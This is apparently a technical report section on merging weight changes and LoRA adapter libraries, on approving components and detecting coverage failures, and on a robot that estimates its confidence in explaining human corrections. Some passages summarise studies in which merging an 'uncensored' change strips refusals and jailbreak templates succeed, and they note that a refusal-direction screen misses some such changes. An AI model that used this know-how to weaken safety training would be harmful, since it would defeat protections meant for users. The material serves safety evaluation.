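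Even on a line, a sweep is reliable only if behaviour changes gradually between the tested points. The calibration study by Hu and colleagues shows that it may not. They blended pretrained models with their instruction-tuned versions, which developers have trained further to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. A coefficient of 0 gives the pretrained model and 1 gives the tuned one. These are the results for the Gemma 3 model with 12 billion weights:

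| Coefficient | Knowledge questions correct (%) | Calibration error | Instructions followed (%) | Toxicity test (higher is safer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.4 | 0.02 | 19.4 | 43.2 |
| 0.5 | 44.1 | 0.27 | 47.5 | 43.3 |
| 0.9 | 41.4 | 0.43 | 76.2 | 58.2 |
| 1 | 39.8 | 0.53 | 77.1 | 86.4 |

Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1. The midpoint model answered more knowledge questions correctly than either parent model, and its calibration error was lower than the tuned model's. Hu and colleagues found similar improvements in other models and recommend blending for this reason.

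Moving a tenth of the way back from the tuned model lost 28 points on the toxicity test, about two thirds of the gap between the parents, but less than one point on instruction following. A tester who measured only usefulness would have missed this drop in safety. The sweep has no points between 0.9 and 1, so it doesn't show how close to 1 the drop begins. A careful tester would measure safety at every point and add points wherever it changes quickly.

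A blend can also score outside the range of its parents. On Qwen2.5-7B, the toxicity score was 82.8 for the tuned model and 60.3 for the pretrained one, but all nine blends scored between 57.8 and 59.3. The blends scored only slightly below the pretrained model, but this still contradicts the paper's statement that no blend is less safe than its pretrained parent.

Raising the coefficient above 1 did much more damage. At 2, Gemma followed only 10 per cent of instructions, and its score on hard maths problems fell from 56 per cent to less than 1 per cent. The permitted range therefore needs an upper limit, even for a weight change that helps at its normal strength.

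### Adding skills to a safety-trained model

People who want a model to be better at maths or programming often add a weight change from a specialist model. In *When Skills Meet Safety*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) built SkillSafe-Bench, a benchmark that measures how this affects safety. They tested two changes separately on each of three open models. One came from a LoRA adapter trained on maths, and the other from a public "uncensored" version of the model, which its makers had altered to stop it refusing requests. Using four merging methods and five coefficients from 0.2 to 1, they produced 120 merged models.

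They sent every model the same 400 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, and counted an attack as successful only if two automatic judges both called the answer harmful. The ranges below cover all the methods and coefficients:

| Model | Attack success before merging (%) | With the maths change (%) | With the uncensored change (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20 | 8–18 | 24–61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17 | 6–8 | 18–55 |
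| Mistral-7B | 48 | 50–67 | 51–65 |

The maths change left refusals intact on Qwen and Llama, which had strong safety training. The apparent improvement is largely an artefact of scoring, mostly on requests to reproduce copyrighted text. Mistral refused less to begin with, and the same kind of change made it comply more often. A component that is safe on one model may therefore be unsafe on another.

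The choice of method made little difference, and results at any given coefficient agreed to within about 3.5 points. This agreement may not hold for larger combinations, because each of these merges contained only one weight change and some of the methods are mainly for resolving conflicts between several.

### Passing fixed tests and resisting attack

Ma and colleagues then tested some of the models on 50 of the harmful requests, using six public jailbreak templates. The maths merges of Qwen2.5-7B complied with 66 to 76 per cent of them, and the Llama merges with 22 to 24 per cent, although both had looked safe on the plain requests. Attacks that searched for effective wording gave the same ranking, but the differences were smaller.

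They repeated the comparison on three more models. The table also includes Qwen2.5-7B and gives attack success before and after adding maths at a coefficient of 0.6:

| Model | Plain requests, before (%) | Plain requests, after (%) | Templates, before (%) | Templates, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20 | 10 | 76 | 70 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8 | 14 | 54 | 70 |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 14 | 16 | 14 |
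| Gemma-2-9B | 2 | 2 | 64 | 60 |

Gemma looked the safest on plain requests, but the attack templates succeeded 60 per cent of the time. Passing a fixed set of requests therefore did not predict resistance to attack.

Most of this weakness came from the original models. The templates worked slightly better on Gemma and Qwen2.5-7B before the merge than after it. Only Qwen2.5-14B became noticeably weaker, with the templates succeeding on 8 more of the 50 requests, and chance could explain some of that increase. However, merging can introduce a weakness. Adding the uncensored change to Phi-4-mini raised the templates' success rate from 16 to 72 per cent. An approver can tell inherited weaknesses from new ones only by attacking the model before and after the merge.

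Ma and colleagues also looked for a way to screen weight changes without running the model. They compared each original model with an uncensored version to find the directions in the weights most closely tied to refusal, then measured how much of a new change lay along them. The overlap was about 99 per cent for the change that uncensored the model and 0.1 per cent for the maths, programming, medicine, finance and law changes. Removing the overlapping part before merging cut attack success on Qwen2.5-7B from 46 to 18 per cent without reducing its maths score.

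The screen misses other ways of weakening refusals. A second uncensored version of Qwen, made by further training, overlapped by only 0.1 per cent, the same as an ordinary skill. Merging it raised attack success from 20 to 47 per cent, and the repair reduced this only to 45. An adapter trained on general instructions overlapped by 3.4 per cent and raised attack success to 28 per cent, and the repair made no difference. The screen is therefore a good basis for rejecting components with a high overlap, but not for approving those with a low one.

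### When the parts compete

Merging can also make a model safer. Ma and colleagues cite earlier work in which it improved resistance to jailbreaks. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) describe a case with both a large gain and a large loss. They fine-tuned two copies of a small Gemma model, one to grade medical requests on a four-level scale of harm and the other to refuse jailbreaks. They then merged the two with equal coefficients, using four methods.

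The original model refused 29 per cent of jailbreaks, while the merged models refused 81 to 85 per cent, close to the specialist's 88 per cent. But the merged models' grading accuracy was 13 per cent or less, compared with 77 per cent for the other specialist and well below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The merged models also refused more harmless requests than the original.

The two weight changes were almost perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.011, so they didn't simply cancel out. But the refusal change was four to five times as large in every layer, which gave it much more influence when the coefficients were equal. Size doesn't fully explain the result, because when Choudhary and colleagues retrained the refuser on far fewer examples, which made its change smaller, three of the methods still left grading accuracy at about 10 per cent or lower. The fourth reached 20 per cent,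 but its refusal rate fell to 29 per cent.

The study tried only equal coefficients, so these results don't establish a coverage failure. Another mixture of the same two models might preserve both abilities. Searching for one along the line between the two models would take little compute.

With more components, even a search over the coefficients can miss good settings. Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026), in *Audit Before You Merge*, merged four public adapters, for maths, programming, medicine and general language tasks, into Llama-3.1-8B:

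| Setting | School-level maths (%) | Programming (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No adapters | 70.7 | 62.8 |
| All four at full strength | 60.3 | 44.5 |
| All four at half strength | 70.5 | 56.1 |
| Coefficients found by search | 67.2 | 55.5 |

The search tried four values for each of the four coefficients in turn, which took 16 trials instead of the 256 (4⁴) needed for a full grid. It selected −0.5 for the maths adapter and full strength for the other three. Many merging methods allow only positive coefficients, so they could not have found this combination. The combination did better than running all four adapters at full strength, but worse on school-level maths than running them at half strength or using no adapters.

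The search began with all four adapters at full strength and changed one at a time, so it never tried turning them all off or setting them all to half strength. Testing settings where all four had the same strength first would have taken only a few trials and found better settings for school-level maths.

### Checking where an adapter came from

An adapter is a set of changes to one particular model and may work quite differently on another, so Aharon and colleagues merged an adapter only if its configuration file named exactly the model they were using. They also required its total weight change (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) to exceed 1.

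Of 80 public adapters chosen at random, only six passed. Among those that loaded, 66 per cent had a mismatched base model. One adapter's public page listed it as suitable for Llama 3.1, but its configuration file specified Llama 3. Including it in a merge increased the loss on school-level maths from 9.2 to 21.7 points. Another adapter, listed as a programming specialist, had a weight change of only 0.02 and did almost nothing.

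An adapter trained on one model can work on a related model. Lowet and Kurzeja trained their adapters on the pretrained version of Qwen and then applied them to the instruction-tuned version. They tested the adapters on the second model, but someone who trusts a mislabelled page may not realise they are transferring an adapter.

The size check catches adapters that do nothing, but it doesn't measure how much effect the others have. The general language adapter had a weight change of 1.1 and lowered the school-level maths score by 5.3 points when used alone. The maths adapter's change was 15 times as large, but it lowered the score by only 4.7 points.

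Many public models lack the information needed for even the first check. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined 1.9 million models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing them. Only 29.6 per cent had a base model listed in their metadata, and 7.1 per cent had their training data listed. Some of the models with no base model listed may have been trained from scratch. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026) identifies undocumented base models as one of the main obstacles to tracing a model's origin, for both publishers and users.

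Aharon and colleagues acknowledge that a harmful adapter can pass both of their checks. Testing each component alone is not enough either, since *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) shows that people can build models that look safe alone but become harmful once merged. An approver who accepts components from outside therefore has to test the merged model, and test it again whenever they add a component to the set.

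## Tasks that no mixture of stored adapters can do

Even if a collection of adapters contains every fact a task requires, there may be no mixture of them that performs the task. An approver can therefore test every merged model and find none that does what a user needs.

### Averaging and routing

An adapter library is a set of LoRA adapters trained separately for the same base model. To handle a new task, an operator can either average the adapters or route between them.

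Averaging uses one set of coefficients for the whole task. *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (Liu, Je and colleagues, 2026) explains that LoraHub (2023), an early method, works this way. LoraHub picks adapters at random, gives each a coefficient, and searches for the values that work best on a few examples of the new task. Routing sets the coefficients while the model runs. Arrow, a routing method, finds the direction in which each adapter acts most strongly. At every layer, it sends each token to the adapters whose directions best match the current activations, so it needs no examples of the new task.

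An operator can average adapters by adding whole updates, Σ cₖBₖAₖ, or by averaging the two factors separately and then multiplying them, (Σ cₖBₖ)(Σ cₖAₖ). The second formula also produces terms such as c₁c₂B₁A₂, which multiply a factor from one adapter by a factor from another. *LORASPACE* (Sathiyalogeswaran, De Silva and colleagues, 2026) compared the two formulas on a library of 48 language adapters. Adding whole updates scored 53.6 and averaging the factors scored 43.6, so an approval has to state the formula as well as the coefficients.

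### Why two stored facts do not combine

Suppose one adapter stores the fact that Anna is married to Ben, and another stores the fact that Ben lives in Lisbon. To tell a user where Anna's spouse lives, the model has to identify Ben and then look up his home. Chen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Position* that, in a simplified model, adding the two adapters does not give the right answer.

Let k be the pattern of activations for the prompt that an adapter learned from. The simplest update that changes the model's answer to that prompt is

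ΔW = (new − old) kᵀ / |k|²,

where "new" and "old" are the vectors for the two answers. On a different prompt with pattern x, the adapter adds (new − old) multiplied by (k·x)/|k|². It therefore promotes its stored answer in proportion to how closely the prompt resembles the original one.

The question about the home of Anna's spouse partly resembles both "Anna's spouse" and "Ben's home". If the resemblances are 0.6 and 0.5, the sum adds 0.6 to the score for "Ben" and 0.5 to the score for "Lisbon". The result blends the two answers because nothing passes the first answer on to the second lookup.

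Doubling the second adapter's coefficient would make "Lisbon" the top answer, but this stops working when the adapters store facts about a second couple. Suppose Clara is married to David, who lives in Oslo. The question names neither Ben nor David, so it resembles "Ben's home" and "David's home" equally. The second adapter therefore raises the scores of "Lisbon" and "Oslo" by the same amount, whether the question is about Anna or Clara. Routing has the same problem because it changes only the coefficients.

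The proof covers a transformer with one layer and one attention head, in the limit of very large width, when only the output weights change. In a deeper model, an early layer could retrieve Ben and a later layer could look up his home. The theorem doesn't rule this out, so experiments are needed to find out whether real models can do it.

### Experiments on models of 3 to 70 billion parameters

Chen and colleagues made up 100 chains, each linking a person to a spouse and the spouse to a home, and wrote 50 phrasings of each kind of question. Some chains used invented names, and others used real names in false pairings, such as Barack Obama and Madonna, so that a model could not answer from its earlier training. The researchers trained one adapter on the marriages and another on the homes, then asked where each person's spouse lives.

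With only these two adapters, accuracy stayed below 10 per cent on all six models, for both averaging and routing, even when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. Adding a third adapter, trained directly on the spouses' homes, made a large difference. These are some of the results for real names:

| Model | Two adapters, routed (%) | Three adapters, averaged (%) | Three adapters, routed (%) |
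|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 1.0 | 10.8 | 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 7.8 | 23.5 | 100 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama, 70 billion | 5.9 | 56.9 | 100 |

The third adapter scored 100 per cent when used alone, but averaging it with the other two lost much of that performance. A library can therefore contain the right component for a task and still fail if the operator combines the components badly.

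Merging may not be the only cause of the failure with two adapters. Chen and colleagues also trained a single adapter on both the marriages and the homes, and it answered only 0 to 11 per cent of the questions. Models may be poor at chaining newly learned facts however they store them. The comparison isn't exact, though, because Chen and colleagues mention step-by-step prompts only for the libraries.

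On a seven-billion-parameter Llama model, fitting the coefficients to half of the target questions raised accuracy on the other half from 3 per cent with equal coefficients to only 21 per cent. Accuracy also stayed low with a larger library. Chen and colleagues combined ten adapters, five for single relations and five for two-step combinations of those relations, and tested the mixture on a sixth two-step combination. Accuracy was below 10 per cent in 22 of 24 tests and never exceeded 21 per cent.

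### When reuse works

Routing succeeded when both adapters had also learned from worked examples of two-step reasoning about other people. Each example found the spouse, asked where that person lived, and then stated the answer. The table gives the range of accuracy across the six models, with routing and real names:

| Extra training material | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 1–9 |
| Worked examples in both adapters | 74–95 |
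| The same questions with only final answers | 1–12 |
| Worked examples in the marriage adapter only | 9–13 |
| Worked examples in the home adapter only | 11–35 |
| Worked examples of related two-step questions | 43–92 |

In the last row, each example paired one of the two relations with a new one, such as where someone's spouse studies. The adapters therefore needed examples of writing out the steps, but not of the exact combination. Writing out the steps probably helps because once the model has written "Ben", the rest of the task is an ordinary question about Ben's home, and the router can switch to the adapter that stores the answer. Averaging can't switch between adapters, and it scored at most 15 per cent even with worked examples in both.

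These results give a developer little reason to rely on this limit to keep dangerous knowledge apart, for instance by putting the two halves of a hazardous procedure in separate adapters. Worked examples about invented people were enough to make real models combine separate facts. A user could also ask for the two halves one after the other.

The theorem does not apply when adapters run in sequence. In *MoRSE* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a planner splits a programming task into subtasks. Different mixtures of adapters then carry out the subtasks in order, and each receives the results of the earlier steps it depends on. Approval of such a system would have to cover the planner and the material passed between steps as well as the adapters.

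Results were weaker on maths problems. Chen and colleagues trained one adapter on school-level problems and another on versions with one extra condition, then tested both together on versions with two extra conditions. A small general-purpose model improved from 5 to 10 per cent with averaging, but two models that already specialised in maths fell from 47 to 24 per cent and from 68 to 34 per cent. These two models sometimes solved problems by writing code, whereas the adapters had learned solutions in ordinary language. After merging, the smaller one stopped using code, and the share of its answers with calculation errors rose from 29 to 56 per cent.

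Chen and colleagues then trained the adapters on reusable code templates that covered all three levels of difficulty. They describe the gains as modest, but only one of the eight merged versions beat its base model, scoring 20 per cent to the base model's 18 on a test of 100 problems. In the revised paper, *When Does LoRA Reuse Work?* (2026), Chen, Hoang and colleagues extend the tests to programming across languages and to questions about history and geography. They conclude that reuse can succeed when the training sets share solution templates, and that it depends more on matching familiar patterns than on combining knowledge logically.

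### A library of 958 public adapters

Chen and colleagues designed their tasks to be hard to combine. Liu and colleagues examined a more ordinary case, using 958 adapters that people had uploaded for one Llama 3.1 model. They tried them on 62 tasks, with 100 labelled examples per task for fitting the coefficients. They also trained a new adapter on the same 100 examples and measured the effect of adding it to the mixture:

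| Method | Stored adapters only (%) | With the new adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal average of 30 adapters | 49.6 | 53.6 |
| Arrow routing, 30 adapters | 47.1 | 61.3 |
| LoraHub, 30 adapters | 56.3 | 66.3 |
| Liu and colleagues' method, 30 adapters | 65.2 | 67.5 |

The base model alone scored 46.7 per cent and the new adapter alone scored 65.7, so the best mixture of fixed adapters came within half a point of training a new one. This is encouraging for confined adaptation, but the method gave up much of the confinement to achieve it. LoraHub sets 30 coefficients, one per adapter, whereas Liu and colleagues set 6,720, one for each adapter in each of seven weight matrices in each of 32 layers.

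A mixture with 6,720 coefficients is very hard to certify. Suppose each coefficient can take eleven values, and we apply the earlier error bound for a finite menu with 10,000 tests and 95 per cent confidence. The gap would be about 6 percentage points for LoraHub's 30 coefficients, but about 90 points for 6,720, which is too wide to be useful.

The stored adapters also contributed less than the second column of the table suggests. Liu and colleagues replaced them with adapters full of random numbers, kept the new adapter, and still scored 67.2 per cent. They conclude that the gain over the new adapter alone comes mostly from a side effect of the fitting that makes the model less likely to overfit, and little from knowledge in the library.

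Adapters for closely related tasks did help. Liu and colleagues got larger gains when they mixed in their own adapters for the other 61 tasks. As they removed the most relevant adapters, the gains shrank until the rest did no better than random ones. A large library may therefore cover a new task poorly unless it contains an adapter for a closely related task. For some of the 62 tasks, none of the 958 public adapters gave a notable improvement when tried one at a time.

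Operators can also use this comparison to test for coverage failures. They train a new adapter on the examples used to fit the coefficients, then test it on fresh cases against the best mixture they found. If the new adapter is clearly better, either the library lacks something the task needs or the search missed better coefficients. Comparing HyRe with other methods gave a similar check on its failures on WILDS. The test needs labelled examples, so operators can't use it to detect failures while the system is running.

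### Projecting a new adapter onto the stored ones

Another way to measure coverage is to treat adapters as vectors and compute how much of a new adapter the stored ones can reproduce. Suppose the stored adapters are a = (1, 0, 0) and b = (1, 1, 0), and the new task requires n = (3, 4, 12). The closest mixture is −a + 4b = (3, 4, 0), the *projection* of n onto the span of a and b. The remainder, (0, 0, 12), is the *residual*, and no choice of coefficients can reduce it.

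Researchers usually report the share of *energy* (squared length) that the projection keeps. Here it keeps 38 per cent of the length (5/13) but 15 per cent of the energy (25 of 169 units). A matrix's energy is the sum of its squared entries, which equals the sum of its squared singular values (how strongly it acts along each of its independent directions).

Sathiyalogeswaran and colleagues applied this idea to whole libraries. In an adapter BA, the rows of A are the directions it reads from a layer's input, and the columns of B are the directions it writes to the output. They stacked these directions for all the adapters in a library and counted how many they needed to keep 99 per cent of the energy:

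| Library | Adapters | Total rank | Directions needed | Directions ÷ total rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, Stable Diffusion XL | 17 | 1,792 | 819 | 0.46 |
| Related language tasks, LoRA-Hub | 48 | 768 | 474 | 0.62 |
| Diverse language tasks, LoRA-Retriever | 48 | 384 | 368 | 0.96 |

The ratios for two other image libraries were 0.57 and 0.47. A low ratio can occur because the adapters share content or because a layer is too narrow to keep them separate. The image model's layers are 640 or 1,280 numbers wide, so adapters with a total rank of 1,792 have to overlap.

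To separate the two explanations, Sathiyalogeswaran and colleagues compared each library with random adapters of the same shape and strength. The image library needed 98 per cent as many directions as its random counterpart, so there was almost no sign of shared content. The diverse language library needed just as many. The related language tasks, measured on a different sample of 48 adapters, needed only 70 per cent as many, which suggests those adapters have something in common.

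### What the held-out adapter shows

Sathiyalogeswaran and colleagues then left out each of the 17 image adapters in turn and projected it onto the directions of the other 16. The projection retained on average only 30 per cent of the adapter's energy (its squared length), ranging from 21 to 45 per cent. That average corresponds to about 55 per cent of the adapter's length.

Mixtures of the stored adapters cannot do better than this, except by a small margin due to the 1 per cent of energy that the method discards. Every mixture reads only from directions that some stored adapter reads, and writes only to directions that some stored adapter writes. This holds for both averaging formulas and for routing at each token. Discarding the 1 per cent matters because, with so many adapters, the full set of directions could fill the layer, and the projection would then keep everything.

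In practice mixtures will usually do much worse than the projection, as a small example shows. Suppose one stored adapter reads input 1 and writes output 1, and another reads input 2 and writes output 2. Adding them with coefficients c₁ and c₂ gives

| | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | c₁ | 0 |
| Output 2 | 0 | c₂ |

A new adapter that reads input 2 and writes output 1 uses only directions already in the library, so the projection keeps all of its energy. But no mixture of this form can reproduce any of it, because the top right entry is always zero. Averaging the factors would fill that entry but would also change the others. In the image library, the projection allows any weighting of about 670,000 combinations of reading and writing directions per layer (roughly 820 × 820), while a mixture of 16 adapters has only 16 coefficients.

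Even the 0.30 may reflect little shared content. In a square layer 1,280 wide, 820 random reading directions and 820 random writing directions would keep (820/1,280)², or about 0.41, of an arbitrary matrix on average. This comparison is rough because the tested layers vary in shape, but it fits the earlier finding that the image adapters overlap about as much as random ones.

Sathiyalogeswaran and colleagues say that a larger library does not help, though their figures show a slow improvement. The share of energy kept rose from 0.10 with 4 stored adapters to 0.18 with 8, 0.26 with 12 and 0.30 with 16. Adding the missing directions themselves took far less, as about 12 per layer were enough to raise the held-out adapter's share to 0.99, but for an approver those directions amount to a new component.

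The projection can also help detect adapters from outside the library. Twenty popular outside adapters kept between 0.15 and 0.64 of their energy, while those in the library kept at least 0.999. A low figure is therefore good evidence that someone has introduced an unapproved adapter. The test can still miss unapproved adapters, such as the one in the small example, which would score 1.

### Distance in weights is not distance in behaviour

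A large residual in the weights may have only a small effect on the model's output. Sathiyalogeswaran and colleagues generated images with five adapters at once, replacing the held-out adapter with its projection. On a scale where 1 means identical, the images averaged 0.982 in similarity to those made with the complete adapter, and the lowest score was 0.936.

The lost energy may still matter. In a related test, images made with no adapters had a similarity score of 0.85 with images made with five, so most of the similarity comes from the base model and the prompt. The damaged adapter was only one of the five, so a drop of 0.018 could be a sizeable part of its contribution.

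Small residuals are no more reassuring, because the part of an adapter that weakens refusals may be a small share of its total energy.

### Do all tasks share one small subspace?

Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) appear to contradict these findings in *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*. They analysed more than 1,200 models and argue that networks with the same architecture converge on a small shared set of directions in each layer. For 500 adapters trained on different tasks for the language model Mistral-7B, they found that 16 or fewer directions per layer held most of the information. Adapters for new tasks still performed well after projection onto the shared directions. These results might suggest that a modest library could cover almost any task.

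The answer depends on what the system may choose. Kaushik and colleagues fix the directions but give each task its own large table of coefficients that set how it uses each direction. In the small example above, this would mean choosing all four entries freely instead of only c₁ and c₂. Their compressed version of the 500 Mistral adapters is about a nineteenth of the original size, so each task still needs up to about 5 per cent of the numbers in a full adapter. The method also adds back an average of the models' weights, which a plain mixture would not include.

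They used the same approach to train for new tasks. For an image classifier with 86 million weights, they froze the shared directions and trained about 10,000 coefficients per task:

| Dataset | All weights trained (%) | Coefficients only (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 92.8 | 90.1 |
| Food101 | 90.7 | 89.1 |
| Flowers | 98.8 | 90.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.0 | 96.7 |
| Pets | 91.2 | 89.4 |

Four of the five results are within three points of full training, which is impressive for so few coefficients. The loss of almost nine points on Flowers suggests that the shared directions don't work equally well for every task, although 10,000 coefficients may also have been too few.

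Much of the apparent conflict therefore disappears, because many tasks can use the same directions even when no mixture of existing adapters performs a particular task. The different counts of directions also reflect different thresholds. Kaushik and colleagues kept only the strongest directions, while Sathiyalogeswaran and colleagues kept 99 per cent of the energy. When the latter lowered their threshold to 50 per cent, the number of directions for a similar image library fell from 785 to 49, and the images changed little.

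Researchers still disagree about how much of a new adapter lies in directions that earlier ones already use. Kaushik and colleagues also projected public adapters for Stable Diffusion XL onto shared directions and found no loss of image quality across ten styles. But that comparison doesn't separate new adapters from those that supplied the directions, so it isn't evidence against the held-out result of 0.30. Kaushik and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't prove universality. It shows when researchers can estimate a shared subspace reliably, but experiments have to establish whether a small one exists.

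This result would not make approval easier even if it held for every task. Someone who trains 10,000 coefficients on shared directions has made a new component, even though every direction came from an approved component. If harmful tasks use the same few directions as harmless ones, checking that an adapter stays within those directions will not show whether it is harmful.

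## A robot that notices it cannot explain what a person wants

A coverage failure doesn't show up in a log of coefficients, because relative weights look the same whether the best component fits well or badly. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020), an early robotics paper on this problem, describes a robot arm that estimates which of its settings best explains a person's behaviour and whether any of them explains it well. In the opening example, a person pushes the arm because she wants cups carried close to the table. The robot has no measure of distance from the table, so no setting can represent what she wants.

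### A model of noisy choices

The robot represents a person's aims as a weighted sum of features it already knows, such as effort and closeness to a laptop. The cost of a path x is

C(x) = Σ θᵢΦᵢ(x),

where Φᵢ(x) measures feature i along the path and θᵢ is its weight. The features play the part of approved components, and a weighting θ is a setting.

The robot assumes that people favour low-cost paths but sometimes choose badly:

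P(x | θ, β) = exp(−βC(x)) / Σ exp(−βC(x′)).

The sum covers every path x′ the person could have chosen. If β is 0, all paths are equally likely, as if the person moved at random. As β grows, the best path under θ becomes almost certain. Most earlier methods fixed β in advance, which in effect assumes that some weighting is right. Bobu and colleagues estimate β along with θ and call it *situational confidence*. If a person cares about something the robot doesn't measure, her choices will tend to look random under every weighting, and β will be low for all of them.

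Doubling every weight and halving β leaves the predictions unchanged, so β can be compared across weightings only if they all have the same length. Bobu and colleagues set that length to 1 and compare 19 weightings at nine values of β, from 0.01 to 100. The robot flags a problem if the most probable β is below a chosen threshold for every weighting.

A small example shows why this helps. Suppose the robot knows only two features, and the person can choose among three paths:

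| Path | Cost in effort | Cost in closeness to the laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Straight across | 0 | 4 |
| Wide detour | 4 | 0 |
| Low, along the table | 2 | 3 |

The person wants the cup near the table and takes the low path. Suppose the robot starts with two equally likely weightings, one that counts only effort and one that counts only the laptop. With β fixed at 5, it becomes 99.3 per cent sure that she cares only about effort. But the chance of her taking the low path was about 1 in 22,000 under that weighting and about 1 in 3 million under the other. A standard learner only compares these two probabilities, so it misses that both are very low.

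Now suppose β can be either 5 or 0.1, and the robot starts by treating both as equally likely. After the same demonstration, it assigns more than 99.9 per cent probability to β = 0.1 and only 52 per cent to the effort weighting. It has learned almost nothing about θ, as it should, because neither weighting is right. If she had gone straight across instead, the effort weighting would have reached 83 per cent, mostly with β = 5. A robot that estimates β can therefore still learn about θ when one of its weightings fits.

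### Demonstrations and corrections

Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide a robot arm holding a coffee cup from a cupboard shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot knew three features: effort, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. When people tried to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave a high β on the correct weighting of these features. The other two came too close to the laptop, which lowered the most probable β for all 12 combined to about 1, compared with about 100 for one of the best demonstrations alone. The robot still found the correct weighting.

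When people tried to keep the cup away from their bodies, a distance the robot didn't measure, β was low for every weighting. Combining the 12 demonstrations lowered it further.

People can also correct a robot by pushing it while it moves. Comparing every weighting and β would take too long during a movement, so the robot uses a shortcut. It works out the smallest push u* that would have changed the known features as much as the actual push u did, and estimates

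β̂ = k / (2λ(|u|² − |u*|²)),

where k is the number of dimensions of the push and λ sets how much people mind the effort. Suppose someone pushes with a strength of 5. If 4.9 would have had the same effect on the known features, the difference of squares is about 1. If a push of 1 would have been enough, the difference is 24, and β̂ is about 24 times smaller. Most of that second push was presumably aimed at something else.

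The robot then scales its learning by p, the probability that its known features explain the push:

new θ = old θ − αp(Φ(pushed path) − Φ(planned path)).

A standard learner sets p to 1. If that learner would change a weight by 0.2, a robot with p = 0.1 changes the weight by 0.02.

In a test with 12 more people, β̂ was significantly higher for pushes about a known feature than for pushes about an unknown one (F(1,521) = 9.91, p = 0.0017). Pushes about unknown features still noticeably changed the known features, so a standard learner would have learned something false from those pushes.

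A third group, of 12 people, corrected the robot while it was learning. In two tasks it carried the cup too high, and in two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each fault, the robot knew the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other. When the feature was missing, estimating β brought the robot's path significantly closer to the desired one than a fixed β did (p = 0.001), and the weights shifted less (p = 0.0025). When the robot knew the feature, neither measure differed significantly. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the estimated β (p = 0.0046), but their ratings of whether the robot completed the task or understood what they wanted did not differ significantly. This is roughly what one would expect, because low confidence stops the robot learning the wrong thing but doesn't supply the missing feature.

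### When β misleads

Bobu and colleagues consider their biggest limitation to be that a known feature can explain the behaviour fairly well by accident, so the robot treats a missing aim as slight noise. This happened when people again kept the cup away from their bodies but started from a different position. Some of their paths also avoided the laptop, and the robot became confident that the laptop was what mattered. Other people's paths went near the laptop, and those gave a low β. An operator who wants to detect a missing component therefore needs varied examples, in which the missing aim and the known ones lead to different behaviour.

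A robot with more features has more difficulty noticing that it cannot explain what a person wants, because some weighting of those features is more likely to fit any one demonstration. It needs more data, and more varied data, to rule out every wrong weighting. So adding pre-approved components to an AI system reduces the number of coverage failures but makes the remaining ones harder to detect.

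The method also cannot distinguish a missing aim from a wrong model of how people choose. When Bobu and colleagues asked people to keep the cup close to the table, the robot's model already included that feature. But its scoring formula added up the distance along the whole path, so the best path was to lower the cup to the table at once and keep it there. Most people lowered the cup gradually, and a single demonstration often left the robot unsure what they wanted, although all 12 demonstrations together gave the right answer.

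These were simple movements with three features. The threshold also needs calibration because β has no absolute meaning. For corrections, the researchers calibrated the method on pushes whose purpose they had assigned, but an operator rarely knows users' purposes so exactly.

### Tests for other systems

Most adaptive systems have no β, but an operator can run a similar check by measuring errors on labelled cases that were not used to choose the coefficients. Suppose the current setting is wrong on 30 per cent of these cases, the best permitted setting on 25 per cent, and an unrestricted model trained offline on 8 per cent. Then a better search for coefficients could remove 5 points, and another 17 points are probably due to a coverage failure. The remaining 8 may come from inconsistent labels or hard cases. The unrestricted model never serves users, so it needs no approval. This comparison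 measures behaviour directly, unlike the projection residual of a new adapter.

The absolute error alone is the easiest of these measures to use. If the approved settings are normally wrong on 10 per cent of cases, an operator could flag any user for whom the system gets 6 or more wrong out of 20. An ordinary user would trigger this about 1 per cent of the time, and a user with a true error rate of 30 per cent about 58 per cent of the time. With 10,000 ordinary users, this rule would still raise more than 100 false alarms, so the operator should investigate a flag before drawing conclusions from it.

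Comparing the restricted model's performance with that of an unrestricted model helps to distinguish noise from a coverage failure, where the approved components leave out one of the person's aims. With little data, the comparison can miss a real failure because the unrestricted model may also do badly. It can also suggest a failure where there is none, because the unrestricted model may do better for reasons unrelated to a missing aim. For instance, a flexible model of the robot demonstrations could learn that people lower cups gradually. The difference in performance would then come from the restricted model's wrong assumption about how people choose their actions.

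Patterns in the remaining errors can suggest what is missing. Errors due to noise should be scattered, whereas a missing component should produce errors that share something, such as a topic or a type of request. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that could look for such patterns as cases arrive. A language model proposes yes-or-no questions about recent items, such as whether a restaurant review mentions the atmosphere. The monitor bets that the answers will differ from those in a reference set, and raises an alarm when its winnings pass a threshold. Because it places each bet before seeing the next item, it can keep changing the question and still control the average time to a false alarm. In the paper's tests, 30 reference items were enough for this.

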